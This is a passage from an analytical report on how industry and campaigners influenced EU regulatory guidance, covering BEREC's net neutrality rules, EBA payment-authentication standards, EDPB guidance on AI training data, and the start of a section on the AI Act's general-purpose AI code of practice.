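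Both were responding to a consultation that BEREC held in spring 2018 to evaluate the regulation and the guidelines. It drew 54 responses, many of which repeated points from 2016. By then the question had become whether anyone would enforce the rules, and the public had lost interest. BEREC consulted on revised guidelines in late 2019 and published them in June 2020 (BEREC, 2020).

In September 2020 the Court of Justice went further than BEREC had. It held that two packages sold by Telenor in Hungary broke the regulation. The packages let customers keep using selected apps at full speed after their data ran out, while Telenor blocked or slowed everything else. Operators had told BEREC in 2016 that nothing in the regulation supported such a reading.

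On 2 September 2021 the Court decided three German cases about zero-rating options from Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom. The companies had brought two of them to contest orders from the German regulator, and a consumer federation had brought the third against Vodafone. The Court reasoned that exempting some apps from the data cap distinguishes between kinds of internet traffic for commercial reasons, which the duty of equal treatment forbids.

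BEREC had to rewrite its guidelines. It consulted on the changes from 15 March to 14 April 2022 (BEREC, 2022) and adopted the new version that June. BEREC now treats zero-rating of particular apps or categories of apps as generally unlawful. Offers that treat all apps alike, such as free data at night, remain possible. Some campaigners had accepted such offers in 2016.

Campaigners therefore got most of the ban that BEREC had refused them. BEREC had told them that a ban would go beyond the regulation, but the Court found that the regulation already contained one, though not in the article on commercial practices that campaigners had mainly relied on. For about five years, the guidelines had been more favourable to operators than the law was. Operators had benefited from BEREC's reading of the regulation without having to win any change to the draft, and they lost that benefit partly because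 two of them went to court.

### Why operators didn't gain more

Net neutrality was unusually easy to campaign on because nearly everyone uses the internet and "slow lanes" for websites need little explanation. The campaigners were also well prepared. The SaveTheInternet.eu coalition launched its first site in December 2013, with tools for contacting members of the European Parliament by fax, phone and email, and campaigned on the regulation until it passed. By June 2016 it had supporters, software and legal expertise ready for the last stage. The coalition had spent years turning a technical issue into a popular one, which Wagner thinks public interest groups struggle to do.

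They also had allies in business. Content companies need networks to carry their services on equal terms, so many opposed the operators on zero-rating and traffic management. The campaign coalition listed open letters from 120 entrepreneurs and investors and from 126 academics, and the support of Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. BEREC had competing commercial arguments and could test each side's claims against the other's. On data transfers four years later, by contrast, trade associations largely took the same position.

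The effect of the half a million emails is harder to determine. BEREC justified its changes by citing the law, accuracy or clarity, never the number of people who had asked for them. The campaigns didn't win their most ambitious demand, a ban on zero-rating. The study of US pressure campaigns mentioned earlier grouped respondents into coalitions. By that method, almost all of these emails would count as coming from a few coalitions with very similar requests.

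But the emails may have mattered more in keeping the guidelines from being weakened. BEREC's draft was already fairly close to what campaigners wanted, and operators had six weeks to push for looser rules, backed by a public warning about 5G. Regulators may have found it easier to refuse because they knew so many people were watching. Comparing the draft with the final text can't test this, because the final text would look the same whether the campaign prevented a retreat or had no effect.

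The regulation itself probably did more to limit the operators. BEREC relied on it in refusing to let providers treat encrypted traffic differently, and in maintaining that selling access to only part of the internet was unlawful. *Comments on BEREC Network Neutrality Consultation* (van Schewick, 2016) supported the latter view by noting that every version of the law had said specialised services must not replace internet access, so legislators had clearly not meant to allow partial access. The campaign had helped to secure a strong text before BEREC began its work, which suggests that the campaign's largest influence on the guidelines came through Parliament.

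Still, the wording left some questions open, as the dispute over zero-rating showed. On those questions, BEREC took a middle position, and neither the manifesto nor the emails changed it much.

A large number of public comments is also an unreliable protection against industry influence, because companies can generate comments too. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including millions that a campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted under the names of people who had never agreed to it.

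## European Banking Authority guidance on payment security

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national banking regulators, heard mostly from businesses when it worked out how people should prove their identity to pay online. These businesses often disagreed with each other. Banks and payment start-ups first argued over a binding standard, and then shops and payment companies argued with the EBA over its guidance on that standard.

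### The rule and who interprets it

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), passed in 2015, requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. The payer has to supply elements from at least two of three categories:

- Knowledge is something only the user knows, such as a PIN.
- Possession is something only the user has, such as a phone.
- Inherence is something the user is, which a fingerprint can show.

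The elements must also be independent, so that a thief who gets hold of one can't use it to obtain the other.

PSD2 left the details to a technical standard, which is binding law. The EBA drafts such standards, the European Commission adopts them, and the European Parliament and the Council can then object. A standard can't cover every product, so the EBA answers later questions through guidelines, published answers and opinions addressed to national regulators. The opinions don't bind anyone, and the EBA doesn't supervise payment firms. But national regulators vote on the opinions as members of its Board of Supervisors, so they have usually helped to choose the interpretations they enforce.

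### Banks against start-ups

The EBA consulted on its draft standard in August 2016 and received roughly 220 responses, about five times the usual number. In *Who benefits from stakeholder consultations?*, Joosen, Leidorf-Tidå and Busuioc (2026) found an average of 44 respondents per standard across 217 technical standards that the EU's three financial agencies proposed between July 2014 and April 2019.

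The most heated dispute was about access to bank accounts. PSD2 opened the accounts to outside firms, such as a budgeting app that shows a customer's balances at several banks, or a service that starts a bank transfer from a shop's website. Many of these firms relied on "screen scraping", which means logging in as the customer and seeing everything the customer can see. The draft standard let banks build a separate interface that would give outside firms only the data they needed. The start-ups feared that the interfaces would be bad because banks had little reason to help competitors. In a June 2017 opinion, the European Banking Authority (2017) called these concerns genuine and said it had heard them from respondents and in discussions with the European Parliament.

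The EBA changed the draft after the consultation and sent it to the Commission in February 2017. In May the Commission proposed further changes, including a fallback that would let the start-ups use the customer's own login page if a bank's interface was unavailable for more than 30 seconds or did not meet the required standard. Banks responded within days in the European Banking Federation's *EBF Statement on EU Commission Position on EBA RTS for PSD2* (2017), which supported shared interfaces and stressed that customers expect banks to protect their personal data.

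The EBA opposed the fallback too. It argued that banks would have to maintain a second compliant way into their accounts, that start-ups would have to pay to connect to both, and that screen scraping was incompatible with PSD2's limits on data access. The Future of European Fintech Alliance, a group of 72 fintechs, challenger banks and associations, replied in *European Fintech Alliance hits back at EBA over screen-scraping*. By 12 July it had 73 members, which disagreed with the EBA "in the strongest terms", according to a statement by one of them, PPRO's *Future of European Fintech Alliance”: EBA’s response undermines objectives of PSD2* (2017).

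In November 2017 the Commission adopted a compromise that kept the fallback but let national regulators exempt a bank whose interface met certain conditions. One condition was that the bank had designed and tested the interface to the satisfaction of the firms that would use it. In a letter to the Commission, *EBA Regulatory Technical Standards on Strong Customer Authentication* (2018), the EBA's chair, Andrea Enria, objected that this made a bank's exemption depend on its competitors' satisfaction. Enria also complained that the Commission had made significant changes without giving the EBA the chance to comment that the procedure required.

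Start-ups did better with the Commission than with the EBA, and so did businesses that make large automated payments. In the 2016 consultation, companies asked for an exemption for corporate payments, but the EBA refused because it had no reliable evidence that all such payments were low risk. The Commission then added an exemption for dedicated corporate payment systems. The EBA offered a narrower version, available only if fraud stayed at or below 0.005% of the value paid. The Commission kept its own version and left national regulators to check that the systems were secure.

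In both cases a second public authority gave firms something that the first had refused. The EBA's opinion mentions "continued lobbying from various market participants", particularly about the Commission's proposal on account access. This is good evidence that lobbying continued after the public consultation ended, but it doesn't show whether any firms persuaded the Commission, or which ones. Promoting competition with banks was one of PSD2's purposes, so the Commission had its own reasons to help start-ups.

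### Are printed card details a secret?

The standard was due to apply from 14 September 2019. Many online shops already used 3-D Secure, the card networks' system for having the shopper's bank check a payment. Someone buying shoes for €80, for example, would type in the card number, expiry date and the security code printed on the card (the CVV), and then a one-time code that the bank had sent to their phone. Many firms counted the card details as knowledge and the phone as possession, which made two elements.

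In June 2018 the EBA said this was wrong. Anyone who has held the card could have read the details printed on it, so they aren't something "only the user knows". The shopper in the example has supplied just one element, the phone, and would also need to give something like a password or a fingerprint.

Six trade associations, representing retailers, online merchants, payment institutions and technology companies, asked the EBA to change its mind in October 2018. Their request, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry letter to European Banking Authority on SCA and CVV authentication* (2018), makes several arguments:

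- Card details are a "questionable authentication factor on its own", but they work well in combination with a one-time code and background fraud checks.
- Fraud on payments that went through 3-D Secure with card details and a code was below 6 basis points, which is less than €6 in every €10,000.
- Banks would struggle to introduce fingerprint or face checks by September 2019, because some customers lacked suitable devices and others might not want to use them.
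- No earlier guidance or consultation had prepared the industry for the change.

They asked the EBA to accept card details and phase them out within three years.

The fraud figure came from the industry, and the letter gives no source for it. Even if accurate, it measured how well the existing method worked, whereas the legal question was whether the method had two elements. The associations had a stronger case on timing. A bank that had planned around card details and text messages needed to give millions of customers a new way to identify themselves, and it learned this from the EBA only 15 months before the deadline.

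In a second opinion, published on 21 June 2019, the EBA examined the available methods in more detail and again rejected printed card details. The table shows how the EBA treated some common methods.

| What the shopper supplies | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Password or PIN | Yes, as knowledge |
| One-time code sent to a phone | Yes, as possession, because it shows that the shopper has the phone |
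| Fingerprint or face scan | Yes, as inherence |
| Number, expiry date and security code printed on the card | No |
| User name or email address | No |
| Card security code that isn't printed on the card and arrives separately | Yes, as knowledge |
| Data about the purchase and device exchanged through 3-D Secure | No |

The last row mattered to the card networks because they were introducing a new version of 3-D Secure that sent banks much more of this data. The data could help a bank spot fraud, but the EBA did not accept it as inherence because it did not describe the shopper's body or behaviour.

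At least one regulator had partly agreed with industry. According to *EBA publishes Opinion on the elements of strong customer authentication under PSD2* (2019), a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the UK's regulator had issued guidance that same month that seemed to accept printed card details as evidence of possession. The EBA's opinion also ruled this out. Consult Hyperion, a payments consultancy, called the opinion "a trifle tardy" and thought a proper reading of the standard would have led to the same conclusions all along. It thought many firms had interpreted the standard very liberally.

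### More time

In its June 2019 opinion, published 12 weeks before the deadline, the EBA also let national regulators give limited extra time to firms that agreed a migration plan with them and carried it out quickly. The European Banking Federation thanked the EBA for its swift response to banks' concerns (*EBF STATEMENT*, 2019), and the European Commission (2019) also welcomed the opinion. In October 2019 the EBA set a common end date of 31 December 2020 for online card payments. The UK, which had left the EU by then, did not enforce the rule fully until March 2022.

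Industry broadly lost on interpretation and won on timing. The EBA twice refused to accept printed card details, and the associations' letter did not change its view. Three years from October 2018 would have given the industry until October 2021, about 25 months past the original deadline. The EBA's end date gave it about 15 of those months, or 60%.

But the extra time helped firms less than its length suggests. The associations had asked the EBA to treat card details as valid during the transition, which would have made their existing method lawful. The EBA kept its interpretation but let regulators hold off enforcing it. In the meantime, firms had to negotiate plans with their regulators, and PSD2 still generally protected customers from losses if their bank had not required strong authentication.

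Industry's loss on interpretation was also partial. One-time codes sent by text message still counted as possession, so banks could keep using them and add a password or a fingerprint check.

It is less clear how much lobbying contributed to the delay. Simmons & Simmons describe the June opinion as a response to concerns about whether the market was ready, and the industry had raised those concerns in writing eight months earlier. But the EBA could have reached the same decision without the letter, because enforcing the rule in September 2019, when many shops and customers were unprepared, would have caused many ordinary purchases to fail. The EBA had also contributed to the problem by explaining its position so late.

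Firms that had relied on a generous reading of the standard also contributed to the problem, and their lack of preparation became an argument for giving them more time. Regulators find this argument hard to resist because strict enforcement would hurt customers as well as the firms. This can happen even when no firm delays on purpose. A firm that expects an extension has less reason to spend money early, and if enough firms wait, the extension becomes necessary.

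The start-ups later got relief through a change to the binding standard. Customers who used budgeting apps had to re-authenticate with their bank every 90 days, and many stopped bothering. In April 2022, after a consultation that drew more than 1,200 responses, the European Banking Authority (2022) published an amendment that required banks to waive strong authentication in most of these cases, so that customers would have to authenticate only every 180 days. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *EBA* (2022), both the waiver and the 180 days were already in the consultation draft, and the EBA kept them while changing other points. The responses therefore can't be what persuaded the EBA to help these firms.

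### Who answers the consultations

The account access dispute had well-organised businesses on both sides, which is not typical of EU financial regulation. Researchers identified 2,677 different participants in 358 consultations that ten EU agencies held in 2013 and 2014. Companies and associations from the regulated industry made up 86% of participants in the EBA's consultations, compared with 77% at BEREC, 69% at the EU's securities regulator and 61% at its insurance and pensions regulator. BEREC's net neutrality consultation, which drew hundreds of thousands of emails, came two years later.

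Consumer groups, trade unions and other non-business organisations made up only about 5% of participants across the ten agencies. They took no part in 70% of the consultations, while the regulated industry was absent from 7%. Non-business groups held a larger share, 12%, of the seats on the agencies' permanent advisory committees, perhaps because the agencies choose the members or the law requires a balance. About 65% of participants took part in only one consultation, while a small group of 115 organisations took part in ten or more.

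These shares don't measure influence, and they can hide disagreement within an industry. Banks and payment start-ups were both regulated firms under PSD2, so a consultation in which they opposed each other's proposals could look as one-sided as one in which every bank agreed. Online shops would count as business outside the regulated industry, although they wanted the same thing as many payment companies on printed card details. *The Interest Ecology of Financial Regulation* (Pagliari and Young, 2016) examines such groups around the financial industry. They mattered in the card dispute, where the EBA heard about customers' convenience from merchants worried about losing sales.

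The number of responses to a consultation can affect what Parliament does afterwards. Joosen and colleagues compared consultations by the three financial agencies with hearings in the European Parliament's economic committee. An additional 59 respondents (one standard deviation) was associated with about 37% more hearings while Parliament had formal powers over the standard. Disagreement among respondents was also associated with more hearings. The effect of turnout was stronger when comments were positive, which the researchers suggest may be because politicians like to associate themselves with popular proposals. The measures of tone and disagreement are crude because they count positive and negative words in the agencies' own summaries of the responses.

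The study covers only technical standards, where Parliament has formal rights to intervene. Parliament has no comparable power over EBA opinions and guidelines, so a group that loses the argument over guidance is less likely to get help from Parliament.

### The French banks go to court

The French banking federation (FBF) instead went to court over a different set of EBA guidelines. These guidelines, issued in March 2016, covered how banks should design and sell retail products, for instance by checking that a product suits its intended customers. Under the EBA's founding law, national regulators are to say whether they will comply with its guidelines and give reasons if they won't. France's regulator, the ACPR, announced in September 2017 that it would comply, and so applied the guidelines to every bank it supervised. Two months later the FBF asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative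 court, to annul that announcement.

The FBF argued that the EBA had no power to issue the guidelines. This was a serious argument because only one of the EU laws that the EBA relied on, the one on mortgages, had express rules about the governance of retail products (Financial Institutions News, *ECJ delivers judgment on EBA Guidelines*, 2021). The Conseil d'État asked the EU Court of Justice for a ruling.

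In July 2021, in Case C-911/19, the Court ruled out a direct action against the guidelines for the same reason that the General Court later gave Meta. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Les orientations sur les modalités de gouvernance et de surveillance des produits* (2021), confirms that the Conseil d'État could refer the question and that the guidelines were valid. The Court found that the EBA had stayed within its powers because the guidelines helped put into practice banks' general duties under EU law to govern themselves soundly.

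The case also settled that an agency can issue guidelines on a subject that the underlying laws don't expressly mention, provided that the guidelines serve those laws' aims. This gives agencies a good deal of discretion. In *The EBA welcomes European Court of Justice ruling supporting EBA guidelines*, the EBA highlighted another part of the ruling, which says that regulators and banks must make "every effort" to comply with guidelines and that national courts should take them into consideration.

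The FBF also lost in France, where the Conseil d'État (2021) ruled in December, four years after the case began. According to Anytime's *Marketing of banking products*, the federation had already said that the Court of Justice's decision confirmed its interest in going to court whenever it considered guidelines contrary to national or EU law. It has since challenged another set of EBA guidelines. Quelhas reports in *The hazards of ESAs guidelines judicial review* that the Conseil d'État decided that case without referring it to the Court of Justice.

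This second case shows a weakness in challenging EU guidelines through national courts. A company or association can contest the guidelines' validity only if it finds a national measure to challenge, and it can't require a lower national court to refer the question. In France there was a measure to challenge because the ACPR publishes a notice each time it adopts EBA guidelines. Where a regulator follows the guidelines without an announcement, a bank may have to wait until the regulator applies them to the bank before it can bring a case.

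## Data protection guidance on AI training and research, 2024–2026

Companies that build chatbots train them on huge quantities of text, much of it copied from public web pages full of names, opinions and personal histories. They can't realistically ask everyone on those pages for consent, so most private developers rely instead on legitimate interests, the legal basis that Meta tried for advertising in 2023. This requires a "balancing test", in which the developer must show that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Whether companies may use Europeans' data for training without consent depends largely on this test. Since 2024 the EDPB has addressed the question in one opinion and two sets of draft guidelines.

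### The Irish request

On 4 September 2024 the DPC asked the Board for an opinion under Article 64(2), the procedure that three other authorities had used earlier that year on consent or pay. According to Finlay, in *All I Want for Christmas Is an EDPB Opinion*, the DPC had never used this power before. In the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* (2024), it explained that people across Europe had complained about AI training, that national authorities disagreed on key points and that the Board had no common position. It asked four questions:

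1. Does a model trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data?
2. How should a developer that relies on legitimate interests for training show that this basis is appropriate?
3. How should a company show the same when it puts a trained model to use?
4. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, may anyone go on using it?

In the second question, the DPC assumed that developers could sometimes rely on legitimate interests and asked only how they should prove their case. The list also left out sensitive data, such as health information or political opinions, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The Board followed the DPC's choice. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists sensitive data, profiling and automated decisions among the topics that the Board excluded, and Matheson's *EDPB publishes eagerly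 anticipated opinion on AI models* attributes the gaps to the DPC's questions. This was not improper, and the Board published the request with redactions, so outsiders can see how the DPC framed its questions. In 2018, outsiders needed noyb's access request to find out what the DPC had proposed.

### The stakeholder event

The Board again had no time for a written consultation. It "exceptionally agreed" to hold an online event, according to the EDPB's *Call for expression of interest to participate in the stakeholder event* (2024). Applications opened and closed on 15 October, according to the EDPB's *Stakeholder event on 'AI models'* (2024). The Board normally registered applicants in order, but reserved the right to favour some for their expertise or to get a range of views. A one-day window suits organisations that pay someone to watch the Board's announcements. The listing *EDPB Consultation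 on AI Models* (2024) gives the expected attendance as more than 150 experts from companies, trade associations, law firms, NGOs and universities.

Fifteen industry associations published a joint position the day before the event. Two of them, CCIA Europe and the Slovak alliance SAPIE, had also lobbied on data transfers in 2020. In eco's *Joint industry statement on the upcoming EDPB Opinion on data processing*, the fifteen associations doubted that a "fast-track opinion" was the right instrument and suggested that fuller guidelines might have suited the subject better. They wanted the same rules for generative AI developers of all sizes and no prescriptive technical steps.

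The most detailed public account of the 5 November event is *Should the GDPR Prohibit AI?* (Barczentewicz, 2024), written by a participant who favoured legitimate interests. It describes three disagreements between the sides.

The first question was whether a trained model contains any personal data. Some participants argued that a language model learns statistical patterns and does not store facts about people. NGO representatives replied that users can extract personal data with the right prompts, and that the only reliable protection was to keep such data out of training. Participants also disagreed about whether to judge a model by its normal use or by what a determined attacker could get out of it.

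Industry representatives and privacy advocates also disagreed about the right to object. Industry representatives said that retraining a model after every objection would cost far too much, and most preferred to let people opt out before training. Privacy advocates answered that the GDPR lets people object after a company has started using their data, and that a deadline before training would defeat the purpose of that right. They argued that companies that profit from AI should pay for respecting people's rights.

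The third was whether a company that can easily ask its own users, such as a social network, should have to get their consent. Barczentewicz thought this would rank consent above the other legal bases, which the GDPR does not do.

Barczentewicz was reporting opponents' arguments as well as allies', so the account may not do justice to the NGOs. The EDPB released its own papers on the event only after someone asked for them. *Protocol of stakeholder event on "AI models" (4th Nov 24)* (Ketterer, 2025) shows that the Board first asked for a more precise request and then released four documents.

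### What Opinion 28/2024 decided

The EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December 2024, six weeks after the event, and rejected the idea that trained models always fall outside the GDPR. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. The assessment has to cover "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. This goes beyond normal use, so a developer would struggle to claim anonymity for a model that outputs a private person's phone number after some clever prompting.

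The Board confirmed that developers may rely on legitimate interests and left national authorities to judge each case. An authority should check whether the developer could have reached its goal with less personal data, and what people could reasonably have expected when they put their data online, which depends partly on the website's privacy settings. If people's rights seem to outweigh the developer's interest, extra safeguards may change that assessment.

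The answer to the fourth question depends on whether personal data remains in the model. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. If personal data remains and another company deploys the model, that company should have checked whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. If the developer deploys it, authorities decide case by case.

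Industry got its most important point, a legal basis other than consent, but did not persuade the Board that models are always anonymous. The NGOs did not persuade it to keep personal data out of training. It is hard to credit the event with either result, because there was no draft to compare with the opinion and the DPC had built legitimate interests into its question two months earlier. EDPB (2024) quotes its chair, Anu Talus, as saying that participants' answers would "feed our reflection", which shows little more than that the Board listened.

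### How companies and regulators used the opinion

Industry read the opinion broadly. The day after the Board adopted it, CCIA Europe's *EDPB Opinion on AI Data Processing* (2024) welcomed it as meaning that "AI models can be properly trained using personal data". The Board had written only that they sometimes can be. In June 2024, at the DPC's request, Meta had paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead and said the opinion had affirmed its original approach. The Board had not assessed Meta's approach, because an opinion of this kind addresses general questions, not the practices of particular companies.

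Regulators found the opinion useful too. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) expected it to help with the many complaints it had received and with its talks with companies before they launched new models in Europe. Those talks are private, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how strictly the DPC applies the opinion. The Board wrote the opinion in 14 weeks, with one event for outsiders, but then cited it repeatedly in its next text on the subject, making it a foundation for longer-lasting guidance.

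### The web scraping draft

On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Web scraping means collecting web pages with automated tools. The industry associations had suggested such guidelines in 2024, but the Board had put the subject in its work programme almost a month before they wrote.

The draft treats consent as an unlikely basis for scraping and sets out when developers can rely on legitimate interests. Its examples show where the Board draws the line:

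- A user posts on an open platform that allows scraping and tells its users so. They can reasonably expect AI developers to collect the post.
- A user posts on a platform that forbids AI training and blocks scrapers, for instance with a robots.txt file, which tells automated tools which pages to leave alone. They can't reasonably expect it.
- A company collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator and takes no extra measures to protect them or prevent misuse. It can't rely on legitimate interests.
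- A company trains a text model only on open sources that people have clearly made public themselves. It leaves out copyrighted work whose owners object, limits what the model can memorise and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. It will generally pass the balancing test.

The last example is the closest the Board has come to telling developers what would be enough. This standard is hard to meet, because a developer has to show that people made the content about them public themselves, and much of the web consists of people writing about others.

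The draft also addresses sensitive data, which the 2024 opinion had left aside. The GDPR forbids using such data unless a specific exception applies, and no filter will catch every forum post that mentions a cancer diagnosis. Read strictly, the ban could make large-scale scraping unlawful. To avoid that result, the Board drew on *GC and Others*, a 2019 Court of Justice ruling that the ban applied to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The Board thinks the same reasoning can cover sensitive data that a developer collects by accident, if the developer filters before collecting, deletes what it finds afterwards, and tests and monitors the model so that it doesn't reveal such data.

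This helps developers a great deal, and at the 2024 event Barczentewicz had compared AI tools to search engines. But his argument was about freedom of expression, and most EU data protection lawyers would have thought of the search engine cases on their own. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a search engine can remove a link when someone complains, whereas the Board acknowledges in the same draft that developers can't easily delete a person's data from a trained model. The Board partly addresses this by asking developers to filter the output and to consider "unlearning" techniques as these improve.

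Industry's other requests were less successful. The Board lists opting out before collection as a safeguard beyond what the law requires, so a developer could not offer it in place of the ordinary right to object. The draft also contains long lists of technical measures, which the associations had hoped to avoid, though the Board leaves developers some choice among them.

The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026, nearly four months, compared with six weeks for the data transfer recommendations. In mid-November the EDPB's consultation page had the draft and a short summary but no submissions, and the EDPB does not appear to have published a final text by early December. In IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), an adviser told companies that they could still influence the guidelines but should expect small changes, not a new structure.

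### The research draft

A developer is more likely to pass the balancing test if its work counts as scientific research. Research also has other advantages under the GDPR, such as keeping data for longer and reusing data collected for another purpose. The GDPR does not define scientific research, but under Recital 159, one of the introductory passages that explain the law's aims, the term should have a "broad" interpretation that includes privately funded research and technological development.

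The Board published draft Guidelines 1/2026 on research on 15 April 2026 and took comments until 25 June. The draft covers commercial research and research that relies on AI, according to Inside Privacy's *Guidelines 1/2026* (2026). It lists six factors that indicate genuine research, including a methodical approach, ethical standards, researchers' independence and the potential to add to knowledge. A company testing which chatbot replies keep customers talking longest might call this research, and the factors would help an authority decide whether it was.

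Meta asked the Board to withdraw the six factors or revise them substantially. It called them "ultra vires", meaning beyond the Board's powers, and accused the Board of acting as "a shadow legislator". To argue that EU law has always defined research broadly, it listed eleven texts from the past three decades, none of which in its view requires peer review, publication or independence. It relied most on Directive 2016/801, which defines research as systematic creative work to increase knowledge and devise new applications. But that directive covers visas and residence permits for researchers and students from outside the EU, so its definition doesn't have to determine when a company may reuse people's data.

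Meta objected much less when the Board's reading suited it. It praised the passages on longer storage and on broad consent, which lets people agree to a whole area of research, and asked the Board to keep the storage passages unchanged. Meta could answer that these points have a basis in the GDPR's text. It could not say the same of its request for a new "intent-derived foreseeability test" for sensitive information that a company can infer from other data. Meta drew this test from case law and general principles, much as the Board did with its factors.

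The academic submission, *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*, also called the draft too remote from everyday research, but it asked the Board for more guidance. It requested clearer examples, a firm distinction between legal duties and good practice, and recommendations to help countries align their national rules. It called the sixth factor vague and proposed leaving judgements of scientific value to researchers, through peer review, whereas Meta had objected to any requirement of peer review.

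Meta and the academics both wanted easier rules for data from social media. Under the draft, researchers who use sensitive posts may have to check whether a platform's settings made users choose to publish them to everyone. The academics called this unrealistic because researchers can't inspect a platform's design. They preferred to check whether the post was openly visible and probably the user's own. Meta wanted the Board to give examples of settings that would count.

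PrivacyNext's *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data* went furthest, asking the Board to withdraw the whole text because the Commission's Digital Omnibus had reopened the definition of research and legislators were still working on it. PrivacyNext, a Brussels organisation on the EU's lobbying register, accepted that most of the factors describe good scientific practice. But it objected that the Board had taken them from sources that legislators had not written into the GDPR, such as a European code of conduct on research integrity.

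The Board still listed the research draft among its closed consultations in late November 2026, and it appears not to have finalised or withdrawn the draft since.

### Changing the law behind the guidance

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), it would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029. Any new wording would override conflicting EDPB guidance.

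Governments agreed on their position in the Council on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the main points on personal data and AI training. The table compares these points with the Board's interpretations and adds the question of research, which PrivacyNext raised.

| Question | The Board's reading | Change proposed |
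|---|---|---|
| What counts as personal data? | Anything that someone could link to a person by means reasonably likely to be used | The Commission wanted to exclude some data that could identify people. The Council kept the current definition and added standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names |
| May developers train on legitimate interests? | Yes, if they pass the test in each case | The Council would clarify this legal ground and the safeguards that go with it |
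| May they use sensitive data? | Only what they collect by accident, under strict conditions | The Council would allow its use for AI training, with new safeguards |
| What is scientific research? | Six indicative factors | The Commission reopened the question of a clearer definition in the GDPR itself |

The Board objected most strongly to the Commission's proposed definition of personal data, because every duty in the GDPR depends on that definition. It opposed the change in a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Governments had resisted it since February, so many of them already agreed with the Board.

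Neither side liked the result. The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package was a step in entirely the wrong direction. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that governments wanted to weaken data protection and open up personal data for AI training. Both descriptions are partly right. Business did not get the narrower definition of personal data, but it may get firmer legal ground for AI training than any EDPB text could offer.

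The overlap between industry's requests and the bill again shows only preference attainment. Trade associations had complained in 2024 that uncertainty about the GDPR was holding back European AI, but the Commission had its own competitiveness agenda and could have made the same proposals without their influence.

The GDPR amendments were not yet law in early December 2026. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, and it had not done so when the Council announced its mandate.

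### Should guidance wait for legislators?

PrivacyNext's argument for leaving contested policy to legislators is strong. Voters can remove a member of the European Parliament but not a data protection official. Legislators are also allowed to weigh privacy against economic growth openly, whereas the Board is supposed to interpret the balance that others have struck. Legislators' work is easier to follow, too. noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the Omnibus to identify members who wanted to weaken people's rights. Nobody could have ranked the authorities that argued over the Irish draft in 2018 this way, because the Board blacked out their names.

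The existing law still applies while legislators decide. More than a year after the Commission's proposal, companies are training models, people are complaining and national authorities have to rule on the complaints. Without common guidance they may rule differently, which is why the DPC went to the Board. PrivacyNext asks what authority organisations should look to during the negotiations, but they would have even less guidance if the Board followed its advice and withdrew the draft.

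A pause would also have unequal effects, because leaving "research" undefined helps a company that wants to describe product development as research but not a university that wants to avoid mistakes. The company may also prefer legislation for less democratic reasons, since it offers a second chance after losing an argument with regulators.

Legislation does not guarantee more careful treatment either. According to a summary on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, the Commission proposed the package without a comprehensive impact assessment, and researchers at the European Trade Union Institute expect it to weaken workers' data rights. PrivacyNext also worries that guidance issued now may sway legislators, but the GDPR makes it the Board's job to advise the Commission on proposed amendments.

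The Board could address much of the objection without withdrawing anything. It could finalise the passages on storage and broad consent, which Meta and the academic respondents largely welcomed, and mark the six factors as provisional until legislators decide whether to define research themselves.

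## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–2025

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, left much of the detail of its rules for the most advanced models to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code with the companies it covers taking part, and each company then decided whether to sign. A company that dislikes an EDPB guideline can argue against it or ignore it. While the experts were still writing the code, a company could also threaten not to sign it.

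### What the code does

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini do. The Act requires every company that supplies one, which it calls a provider, to document the model and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Commission explains in separate guidelines who counts as a provider. Under Article 55, providers of models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article covers these duties in a few lines and doesn't specify, for example, which tests a company must run or whether outsiders should run them.

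The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a safety and security chapter for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The last of these, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out ten commitments. Signatories write a framework for managing systemic risks, which in most cases must include measurable capability tiers. They assess each model before release and send a report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. If they find the risks unacceptable, they must not go ahead until they have reduced them.

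According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of national governments, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, however. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and persuade the AI Office by other means that it complies.

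### Three drafts and a late final text

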